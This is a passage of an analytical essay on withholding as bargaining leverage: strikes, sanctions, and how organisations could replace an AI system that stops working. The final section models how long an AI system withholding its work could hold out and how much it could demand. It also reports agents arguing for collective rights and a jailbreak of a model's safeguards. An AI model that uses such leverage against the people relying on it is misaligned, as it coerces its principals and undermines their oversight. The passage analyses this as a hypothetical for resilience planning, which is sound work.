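Strikes are probably the best-studied form of withholding. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks described wage bargaining with two curves. One shows the highest wage an employer will pay to avoid a strike, which rises with the strike's expected length. The other shows the lowest wage workers will accept instead of striking, which falls as the expected length grows. The curves cross at the highest wage that a skilful union can get by threatening to strike.

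If both sides knew the curves, they could agree on that wage without a strike. Hicks therefore blamed most strikes on poor negotiation, though he thought a union might have to strike occasionally to keep its threat believable. Later economists tried to explain why sensible negotiators still end up in strikes. *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compared three kinds of explanation with evidence from Canada and the United States. One is the war of attrition. In signalling models, a firm endures a strike to prove that it can't afford a large rise. In screening models, the union starts with a high demand and gradually lowers it to find out what the firm can afford.

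A union may not know whether a firm has many orders or few when it asks for an 8 per cent pay rise. A busy firm would lose so much in a strike that it agrees quickly, while a firm with few orders holds out until the union asks for 3 per cent. Longer strikes then end with smaller rises, even though no employer has found a substitute for its workers. Smaller settlements after longer strikes are therefore weak evidence that strikers lose leverage over time.

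Tracy (1986), in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, found some support for explaining strikes by uncertainty about the firm's profits, using major American contract negotiations from 1973 to 1977. But such uncertainty does not easily explain long strikes. If a union can make a new offer every hour, it can find out within an afternoon what the firm will pay. Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, showed that long strikes are possible if there is some delay between offers and if the firm's profitability may drop after a certain point, such as when its stocks run out or its customers start to leave.

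Both sides try to change how the losses develop. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* gives examples of a firm that builds up 30 days of stock before a strike deadline or plans to hire replacement workers, and a union that arranges strike pay. The paper also cites evidence that strikes last longer when business is bad. This fits the idea of a concession window, because a firm with few orders loses less by staying shut and so has less reason to settle.

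John Kennan studied 566 strikes over new contracts in American manufacturing between 1968 and 1976. They lasted about 44 days on average, but half ended within about four weeks. There is weaker evidence that longer strikes end in worse settlements for workers. Sheena McConnell's 1989 study of American contracts estimated that wages were about 3 per cent lower after a strike of 100 days, while David Card found no clear decline in Canada. A 3 per cent reduction over a three-year contract would still cost a worker much less than the 100 days of lost pay, which is more than a quarter of a year's wages.

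Strikers' leverage doesn't seem to fall sharply over a few months, at least in the strikes that happen. These strikes are a select group, because workers whom the firm could replace within a week would rarely strike. Unions can also apply pressure without stopping work. In *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, Cramton and Tracy stress that when a contract expires, union members can keep working under the old terms while the union bargains. They call this a holdout and argue that unions often find it advantageous. Early bargaining models left out this option by assuming that a union could only strike.

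### Do sanctions work early or late?

Sanctions usually last much longer than strikes, which gives targets more time to adapt. Sanctions are an imperfect test of withholding supply, since many also stop the target from selling its own goods or using foreign banks.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether time helps or hurts the country imposing sanctions. Some argue that the effects build up like a slow poison until the target collapses. Economists usually argue that the damage fades as the target reorganises its production and trade.

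The first large database of sanctions, compiled by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, seemed to support giving sanctions time to work. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk used its 116-case edition and reported that more than half of the successful sanctions had taken two years or more. But the recorded lengths were unreliable. In nearly a tenth of the cases, rounding made the sanctions look at least four times as long as they were.

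Dashti-Gibson, Davis and Radcliff (1997), in *On the Determinants of the Success of Economic Sanctions*, used the same database for 1914 to 1989 to test whether success depended on how long sanctions had been in force, along with factors such as the cost to the target and its trade with the country imposing them. When the aim was to destabilise a government, success depended mostly on how stable the target had been beforehand. For other aims, financial sanctions worked best. Duration was not the main factor in either case. They also found a modest downward trend over time in how well sanctions served these other aims, which is at most weak evidence that waiting longer doesn't help. Because the early statistical studies all used this database, as Nooruddin (2011) notes, their results don't independently support one another.

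Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, set out to explain why most successes come in the first two years. This and van Bergeijk's earlier finding that most successes took at least two years can both be true, because successes that took exactly two years count towards both. For example, if 40 per cent of successes took one year, 20 per cent took two and 40 per cent took longer, then 60 per cent took at least two years and 60 per cent took no more than two.

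VoxEU's *Could Iranian sanctions work?* estimated how losing oil and gas income would affect Iran's political system. In its estimates, the loss moved the country towards democracy, but the effect was statistically significant only in the first two years and turned negative after six or seven. The article concluded that sanctions could soften Iran's position only in the short run. Later events partly support this. Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013, less than two years after the EU had agreed to ban Iranian oil. But Iranians had also elected a more conciliatory president that summer, and the final agreement came only in July 2015.

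The Global Sanctions Database is much larger, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions imposed in the 1950s that have since ended lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for those imposed in the 2010s. This doesn't show that targets now concede faster. The average leaves out sanctions still in force, so one imposed in 2015 is counted only if it ended by 2023, after at most about eight years. Sanctions may also have ended without the target conceding. Across the database, many sanctions ended quickly and a few lasted for decades.

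Recent work gives more reason to think that sanctions are weaker when imposed slowly. Iacoviello argues that Russia could prepare after 2014 because governments tightened sanctions gradually. In 1935 the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia but left out oil. Italy pushed for self-sufficiency and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings. Its army took the Ethiopian capital less than six months after the sanctions began, and the League soon lifted them.

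Targets can also adapt quickly. From late 2022, Western countries tried to limit Russia's oil income by letting their shipping and insurance firms handle its oil only below a set price. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) says that Russia's "shadow fleet", tankers that operate outside Western control, probably offset much of this price cap within a year. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions raised Iran's output in some branches of farming by up to 30 per cent. They think such adaptation may make sanctions less likely to succeed over time. But Iacoviello cites an estimate that comprehensive sanctions reduce a target's GDP by about 2 percentage points a year, with the effects adding up. An economy can therefore fall further behind while it adapts, though lifting the sanctions might not recover what it has already lost.

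### Why the findings conflict

The most important problem is that threats which work immediately never become sanctions. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes. The target gives in to the threat in 40 of them. The governments impose sanctions in the other 60, and 15 of those targets give in later. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25 per cent, although the policy worked in 55 of the 100 disputes.

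The success rates in this paragraph are invented, but they are close to the real ones. Felbermayr and colleagues report success in around a quarter of imposed sanctions in older data, and in over half of cases once researchers included threats. Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, describe one school of thought, in which sanctions work mainly at the threat stage, if they work at all. Russia's gas cut-off fits this pattern, since Russia gained more from the threat than from carrying it out. Iran, by contrast, got the June 2026 agreement after closing the Strait of Hormuz.

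This selection hides many of the fastest concessions. It also means that the targets that do face sanctions are unusually determined or unusually doubtful that the threat is real. Those that doubted the threat may give in once the sanctions start to hurt.

A second kind of selection can make sanctions appear to weaken when they don't. Suppose that 50 of 100 targets will never concede and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of conceding each year. In the first year, about 25 concede. In the second year, about 12 or 13 of the remaining 75 do, and in the third, about six of the remaining 62 or 63. The yearly success rate falls from 25 to 17 to 10 per cent, although no target has adapted. An early cluster of successes could therefore come from fading leverage or from differences in how likely targets are to concede.

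Late successes are just as hard to interpret. The Global Sanctions Database classifies outcomes partly from official announcements, and a government that wants to end old sanctions may claim success after changing its aims. Some targets change course for other reasons, such as a war or a new leader. In *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?*, van Bergeijk (2019) calls it disturbing that decades of research have not produced agreement on whether sanctions work. The evidence on timing is weaker still. It shows that some targets concede after a delay, but it does not rule out that a long cut-off is usually a sign of failure.

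### The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023

On 2 May 2023, about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped writing for American film and television. Besides better pay, they wanted limits on AI. They feared that studios would soon have chatbots draft scripts and pay writers less to fix them.

ChatGPT was five months old and couldn't do the writers' job. But the guild's contracts usually last three years, and by the next negotiation the studios might have had a much better substitute. The writers were more worried about losing leverage from one contract to the next than from week to week.

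In 2022, many artists thought that people were exaggerating the threat from AI image generators, according to Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023). Within a year, the images had improved so much that many artists lost their income. Park and Tegmark think that those who had waited probably missed opportunities to resist.

The studios could wait at first because they had finished shows to release and were saving money on production. In July, an unnamed executive told the trade publication Deadline that the plan was to let the strike drag on until writers began losing their homes. The studios' association said such anonymous sources didn't speak for it. Actors also went on strike that month, halting most of the remaining productions, and the studios faced growing gaps in their schedules.

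The writers' strike ended after 148 days. The guild valued the new contract at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike and $429 million for its own original demands. Under the contract, studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they are given comes from AI.

The writers got a better offer by holding out for nearly five months, while the studios used up finished work and AI could not yet really replace them. The contract protected the writers only until May 2026, when the studios could bargain again after three more years of progress in AI.

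## What could replace a withheld AI system, and how quickly?

A firm that loses an AI system usually has more fallbacks than a factory that loses its gas, and it can switch to some of them within minutes. It may be able to use an older version of the same model, a rival's model, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If no AI system can do the work, the firm can use ordinary software, give the work to people or leave it undone.

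Continuity planners, who prepare organisations for interruptions, compare how long a task can stop before the damage becomes intolerable with how long a fallback takes to start. A bank that uses AI to check card payments for fraud can go only minutes without it, while a marketing team that uses it to draft a monthly newsletter can wait weeks. If both need three days to switch to another model, the delay causes a crisis at the bank but hardly affects the marketing team.

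The delays below are rough estimates for a firm that has made no preparations.

| Fallback | Likely delay | What causes the delay | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the same model | Minutes to days | Checking that prompts and connected software still work | Some quality, mainly on the hardest tasks |
| Rival's model | Minutes for a chatbot, months for a deeply integrated system | Testing, integration, contracts, security approval, computing capacity | Often little, once the new model is properly connected |
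| Open-weight model | Days to months | Finding computers and people to run it, then testing | A few months of AI progress |
| Ordinary software | Days if the old program still exists, otherwise months or years | Specifying, writing and testing it | Flexibility, since it handles only cases that somebody foresaw |
| Human workers | Hours for a few tasks, months for most | Hiring and retraining | Speed and volume |
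| Doing without | None for optional work, years for the rest | Redesigning products and services | Everything the work was worth |

### An earlier version of the same model

A developer that has kept an earlier version can usually bring it back within a day or two. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the full rollback took about 24 hours.

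In June 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 had to switch back to an earlier version themselves. Anthropic had released Fable 5, its most capable general model, on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Its other models kept working. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after about 18 days.

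Most users could return to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Few could have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days, so the suspension is a weak test of what firms would lose if a long-established model disappeared.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives some evidence of the quality gap between Fable 5 and its substitutes on one task. The government had acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software. When Anthropic repeated the test, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous, and results on a routine task are weak evidence about the hardest ones. According to Anthropic, no other model could match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting such flaws, so its users had worse substitutes than Fable 5's users did. The government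 let some American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 from 26 June.

Fable 5 returned with more restrictions than before. Anthropic had added a filter that passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and admitted that the filter would catch more harmless coding requests than before. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and would soon have to pay extra to use it. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended their access by a few days after complaints, and that one of its engineers said Fable 5 would return to the standard plans when "capacity allows".

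A group called BridgeMind claimed that the model's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks now went to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* notes that nobody had independently verified this. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement between Anthropic and the government a "fragile truce", and that fragility gave users another reason to keep an alternative ready.

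Even a change of version can break software a firm has built around a model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of its answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. A programmer could fix that in minutes, but somebody has to notice it first, so a careful firm tests its whole system before relying on a different version.

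An earlier version of a model is a good fallback when the model refuses to work and its developer wants the work done. It doesn't help a customer the developer is cutting off, because the developer can withdraw every version at once.

### A rival's model

The US government tested this fallback on a large scale in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. Although the government ended the relationship itself, it had to replace the same AI system as it would have if Anthropic had cut it off.

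Agencies that used Claude as a chatbot switched within days. The State Department's internal chatbot would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to a staff memo quoted in The Hans India's *US Agencies Drop Anthropic, Shift AI Systems to OpenAI*. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called that almost year-old model outdated. The health department had given Claude to all its staff only in December. It disabled Claude but kept staff members' past conversations, FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports. Within days of the order, an investor said his defence companies were already replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief.

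The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude. In February, Claude was the only AI model on its classified networks, and sources quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* doubted that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, could directly replace it. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in an interview that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June officials were still testing replacements for classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The phase-out deadline passed in late August. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting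 of Anthropic* (2026) reports, and on 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

Accounts of the final months conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. He also said that Maven, the military's main system for organising intelligence, had switched "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude, which was built into Maven, in the week before the October announcement. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, as saying the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play".

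Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. The missed deadline fits their account better.

Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said in October that replacing Claude had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar was talking about his own company's product, but he may well be right, because the Pentagon could keep using Claude until the replacements were ready. An orderly replacement during a war therefore took seven months. If Claude had stopped without warning in February, the Pentagon would probably have installed a substitute much sooner, but it would have worked less well.

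Some of the loss came from missing connections rather than weaker models. An official quoted by Vincent said they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, work that took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, the official said, could not read an email inbox or let users build agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but an equally capable rival model can still be a poor substitute until someone connects it to the files and programs it needs.

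The Pentagon will find it easier to replace a model next time. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) lists the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support their critical work, and to test those plans.

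#### Notice and newer models

Contracts can give a buyer time to prepare. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had just bought, because it didn't trust Musk's companies to respect its terms. OpenAI proposed to end access 76 days later, on 12 November, which it described as the longest notice the contract provided (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

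Cursor's users could easily have replaced most of what they stood to lose. The tool already offered models from several companies. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* quotes a post in which Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of user traffic. Within hours of the notice, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia. Users who preferred OpenAI's models could also pay the company directly and connect their own account, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that this would not work for autocomplete or background agents.

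OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access on the day of the deadline and signed a new agreement on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* describes the agreement as including stronger protections on how customers may use OpenAI's models. The companies disclosed almost nothing about these protections, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, so it is hard to tell how much SpaceX conceded.

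OpenAI did immediately withhold access to any new models. A customer that keeps its old model loses nothing on the first day, but it falls further behind each time the supplier releases a better one. This loss can grow rather than fade. It stays small only if rivals improve about as fast as the supplier, as they have in recent years.

#### Room for everyone who switches

If a leading model stops, millions of users may look for another within the same hour. Suppose the model was answering 40 of every 100 requests, and its rivals were answering the other 60 with 80 per cent of their computing capacity. At full capacity the rivals could answer 75, leaving room for only 15 of the 40 diverted requests. They would have to raise prices, limit use or turn people away.

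ChatGPT, Claude and the search tool Perplexity all failed on the morning of 4 June 2024. The news site TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two, though it had no confirmation.

A shortage of AI may ease sooner than a shortage of oil, because when an AI system stops working, the computers that ran it sit idle. Their owner can run an older version or an open-weight model on them within hours or days. Renting them to a rival takes longer because the two companies must agree on terms, but such deals are already common. According to Clubic, Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity.

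### An open-weight model

Once a firm has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't take it back. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

With a lag of four months, a firm that switches to an open-weight model gets roughly what the best closed models could do four months earlier. If the firm was happy with its AI system in the spring, an open-weight model should do much the same work in the autumn. The firm loses more if it has since begun to use AI for tasks that only the newest models can do. Test scores may overstate the ability of open-weight models, because developers can tune a model to the kinds of question used in well-known tests.

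Setting up a replacement model can take longer than choosing it. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned during training. At one byte each, they need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, only 640 in total. Compressing each parameter to half a byte makes the model fit, with some loss of quality. A firm also needs engineers who can keep the server running, and enough servers for all its staff.

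Most firms would instead pay a cloud company to run the model for them. That takes minutes in normal times, but after a large cut-off the cloud companies would face the same rush of customers as the rivals. Long-term capacity is expensive. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a developer of open models, agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month until 2029 for access to chips. After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so developers of open models can lose their supply too.

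### Ordinary software

Before they had AI systems, firms sorted email with fixed rules and answered customers with telephone menus. A firm that kept its old program can switch back to it in a few days. It then loses the ability to handle cases the rules can't, such as when a customer describes two problems in one sentence.

Writing a new program takes much longer, because somebody has to work out which rules it should follow. Large projects also often overrun. Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined 1,471 technology projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011) and found that one in six went far over budget. On average, those projects cost three times as much as planned and took almost 70 per cent longer. AI now makes programming faster, but only for a firm that still has an AI system that will write the program.

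### Human workers

How well people can take over depends first on how much of the work AI was doing. If AI does a share *a* of the work and people do the rest, replacing it takes

*a*/(1 − *a*)

times as many additional workers as the firm already has. If the existing workers have also lost a tenth of their skill, and the new ones are no better, the firm needs more still.

| Share of the work that AI did | Extra workers needed | Extra workers needed if everyone is 10% less productive |
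|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 23% |
| 25% | 33% | 48% |
| 50% | 100% | 122% |
| 80% | 400% | 456% |

For the economy as a whole, the share is probably still near the top of this table. About 22 per cent of businesses surveyed by the US Census Bureau in 2026 said they used AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. The survey counts a firm whether it uses AI for one task or for most of them. Economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that American workers used generative AI, which produces text, code or images, during 5.7 per cent of their working hours in August 2025. That figure is more than a year old, and an hour spent using AI doesn't mean that AI replaced an hour of work.

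AI companies report far greater reliance. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026. It also says Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the second. They also overstate what people would have to replace, because programmers without AI would skip much of the code that is worth writing only when it takes little effort. Still, they suggest how quickly reliance can grow in a firm that wants it to.

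#### Finding people

Employers usually fill a vacancy fairly quickly. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, found that American vacancies lasted about 20 days on average. But new workers then have to learn the job. Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012), in *The Costs of Hiring Skilled Workers*, estimated that hiring one skilled worker cost a Swiss firm the equivalent of 10 to 17 weeks' wages, including the output lost while the newcomer was learning.

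Those estimates describe firms that hire a few people at a time. An insurer that lost an AI system handling half of its claims would have to double its claims staff, and its experienced people would spend much of their time training the new hires. For the first few weeks, it might process fewer claims than if it had hired nobody.

#### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then used it in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three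 months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients when working without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

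The drop in adenoma detection could still have causes other than lost skill. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The clinics were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Rushed or tired doctors may miss more. The study also didn't follow the doctors after the clinics stopped using AI, so it doesn't show how soon they would have regained any lost skill. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully at the edges of the screen might relearn the habit in a week.

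A withheld AI system would take longer to replace if people had never learned to do its work themselves. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

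A firm that loses its AI system might manage well with people for as long as it still employs those who did the work before AI arrived. Ten years on, many of them will have retired, and their successors may never have done the work themselves. The longer the firm relies on AI, the more slowly it can switch back to people, unless it keeps them in practice, as airlines do when they make pilots land by hand.

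### Doing without

Users' quickest response is to put work off, as they usually do in an outage. When a fault disrupted ChatGPT for much of 10 June 2025, most users could wait for it to come back.

A longer interruption began in Italy at the end of March 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable for four weeks after the data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, so many of them probably regained access to ChatGPT that way.

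This may not have been a fast adjustment to the ban. In a later version of the study, with data on more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code in the first days of the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so most programmers probably still knew how to work without it.

Some AI work can stop for months with little harm, because what AI has already produced keeps working. The code that Claude wrote for Anthropic last year will run even if Claude writes no more. This protects Anthropic until the code needs repairs and no employee understands it.

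Dropping work permanently takes longest. A hospital that relies on AI to write up consultations could shorten its notes, but it may first have to persuade insurers and regulators to require less. An online shop that uses AI to answer customers in 40 languages could withdraw from its smaller markets, but it would have to close accounts and honour existing orders.

### When many models stop together

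The fastest fallbacks depend on another AI system that can and will do the work. Suppose a firm has arranged three alternative models, each with a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when needed. If the causes are unrelated, all three will be unavailable in one in 1,000 cut-offs. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that something stops them all, the firm will have no alternative in about one in 20 cut-offs, and adding a fourth model would hardly help.

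Shared infrastructure has already disrupted competing AI systems at the same time. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for several hours. Competing developers also rent computers in the same data centres, and a government could order several developers to suspend their models on the same day.

A cut-off could also spread because models share a disposition to refuse. If a model refuses to work because of something it learned in training, its earlier versions may have learned it too. The developer could return to a version without the disposition, but that might mean going back several versions and losing a little quality with each one.

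Some evidence suggests that models pass on or share unexpected traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, but only if both had started from the same or a closely matched base model. Such traits may therefore spread more easily among versions of one company's model than between different companies' models. But in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similarities between companies too. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Neither result involves a refusal to work, so these studies only make a shared refusal more plausible.

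Engineers may be able to remove a model's disposition to refuse instead of replacing the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open-weight models and found that each one's refusals of harmful requests depended on a single pattern of internal activity. Erasing that pattern took little computing power and made the models comply, while leaving their other abilities mostly intact. The method might work less well on a model that refused for strategic reasons or pretended to cooperate while doing poor work.

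If neither replacement nor repair works, firms can only use ordinary software, hire people or do without, and they all turn to these options at the same time. Suppose AI was doing 10 per cent of all the work in an economy. Replacing it would take 11 additional workers for every 100 already employed. If 5 per cent of the workforce is unemployed, there are only about five unemployed people for every 100 with jobs, and many of them would lack the right skills. People with jobs could work longer hours, and some retired people might return. But for the first months, much of the work AI had done would not get done, and the loss would depend heavily on whether people could choose what to leave undone.

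## How fast would a withholding AI system have to win concessions?

As of early December 2026, no AI system is known to have withheld its work to win concessions from the people who relied on it. Any estimate of how quickly such a system would have to win them must therefore rely on modeling and on how people have responded to other emergencies.

AI agents have shown some of the behaviour that a strike would need. Mint's *Can AI agents of the world unite?* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which three economists had agents built on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini summarise documents, kept telling them their work wasn't good enough and threatened to replace them. The agents argued for collective rights and sent other agents messages about their struggles. They may only have been imitating what people write about bad jobs, as The Indian Express' *The AI agent is learning workers’ rights*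 suggests. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, documented agents giving up their own chance of completing a task to help their group. Human strikers make a similar sacrifice, but to put pressure on an employer.

### Days, weeks or years

Suppose a firm loses €100,000 in the first week after its AI system stops working, and the system demands a concession that would cost six times that, or €600,000. The length of the concession window, the period in which conceding costs less than holding out, depends heavily on how quickly the firm can adapt.

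If the firm can switch to rival models, its weekly loss might halve every week. The total loss ahead is only about €144,000, so the firm should refuse, and there is no window. If the firm has to connect and test another model throughout its business, the loss might halve every eight weeks, which gives a window of about 7.5 weeks. If no other AI system can do the work and people have to relearn it, the loss might halve every 52 weeks, which gives a window of about 190 weeks, or more than three and a half years.

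For this demand, a window opens only if the half-life is longer than about 4.2 weeks. Other demands give different results.

| Cost of the demand, in weeks of the initial loss | Shortest half-life that opens a window | Window with a half-life of 1 week | With 8 weeks | With 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 weeks | About 4 days | 28 weeks | 324 weeks |
| 3 | 2.1 weeks | None | 15.5 weeks | 242 weeks |
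| 6 | 4.2 weeks | None | 7.5 weeks | 190 weeks |
| 12 | 8.3 weeks | None | None | 138 weeks |
| 52 | 36 weeks | None | None | 27 weeks |

These inputs are all assumptions. Nobody has measured an adjustment half-life for the loss of an AI system, and a real loss might not halve at a steady rate, so the table is more useful for comparing cases than for predicting any of them. An AI system with rivals ready to replace it would have to ask for very little and get an answer within days. If only retrained people could take over its work, it could ask for a year's worth of the initial loss and wait half a year for an answer.

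### How long people take to decide

An AI system might make its demand in seconds, but the people who would have to agree need time to understand it, work out who has the authority to answer, and often persuade others. Past emergencies give some idea of how long this takes.

| Emergency | Decision | Time from start to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | The company paid about $4.4 million | About one day |
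| US air traffic controllers' strike, 3 August 1981 | The government dismissed more than 11,000 strikers | Two days |
| Failure of Silicon Valley Bank, 10 March 2023 | The US government guaranteed all its deposits | Two days |
| Closure of the Strait of Hormuz, 28 February 2026 | IEA members agreed to release emergency oil | 11 days |
| Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue | 18 days |
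| Arab oil embargo, 17 October 1973 | The European Community issued its statement on Israel | 20 days |
| Hollywood writers' strike, 2 May 2023 | The studios reached a tentative agreement with the writers | 145 days |

The Colonial Pipeline attack is probably the closest precedent. Criminals locked the company's data and demanded money to unlock it, and the company shut a pipeline that carried almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Its chief executive could decide to pay without asking a parliament or an ally. The unlocking tool the criminals supplied was so slow that the company also relied on its own backups. The pipeline restarted on 12 May.

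Buyers can also decide quickly to refuse. Ireland's health service suffered a ransomware attack a week after Colonial and refused to pay, although it took about four months to restore its systems. In 1981 President Reagan gave striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return to work, then dismissed those who stayed out. Supervisors and military controllers kept many flights going, but rebuilding the workforce took years. Under the window formula, such slow adjustment should have given the controllers a strong position, but conceding would have harmed the government beyond the expense of the pay rise, because the strike was illegal and giving in might have encouraged other federal employees to strike.

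These cases are famous partly because someone acted decisively, so they may make decisions look faster than they usually are. They still suggest that a single executive can respond within a day or two, while legislatures and alliances need weeks. Negotiating detailed terms can take months.

The longer the decision takes, the less a withholding AI system can obtain. The next table shows the largest demand still worth accepting at the time of the decision, again measured in weeks of the initial loss.

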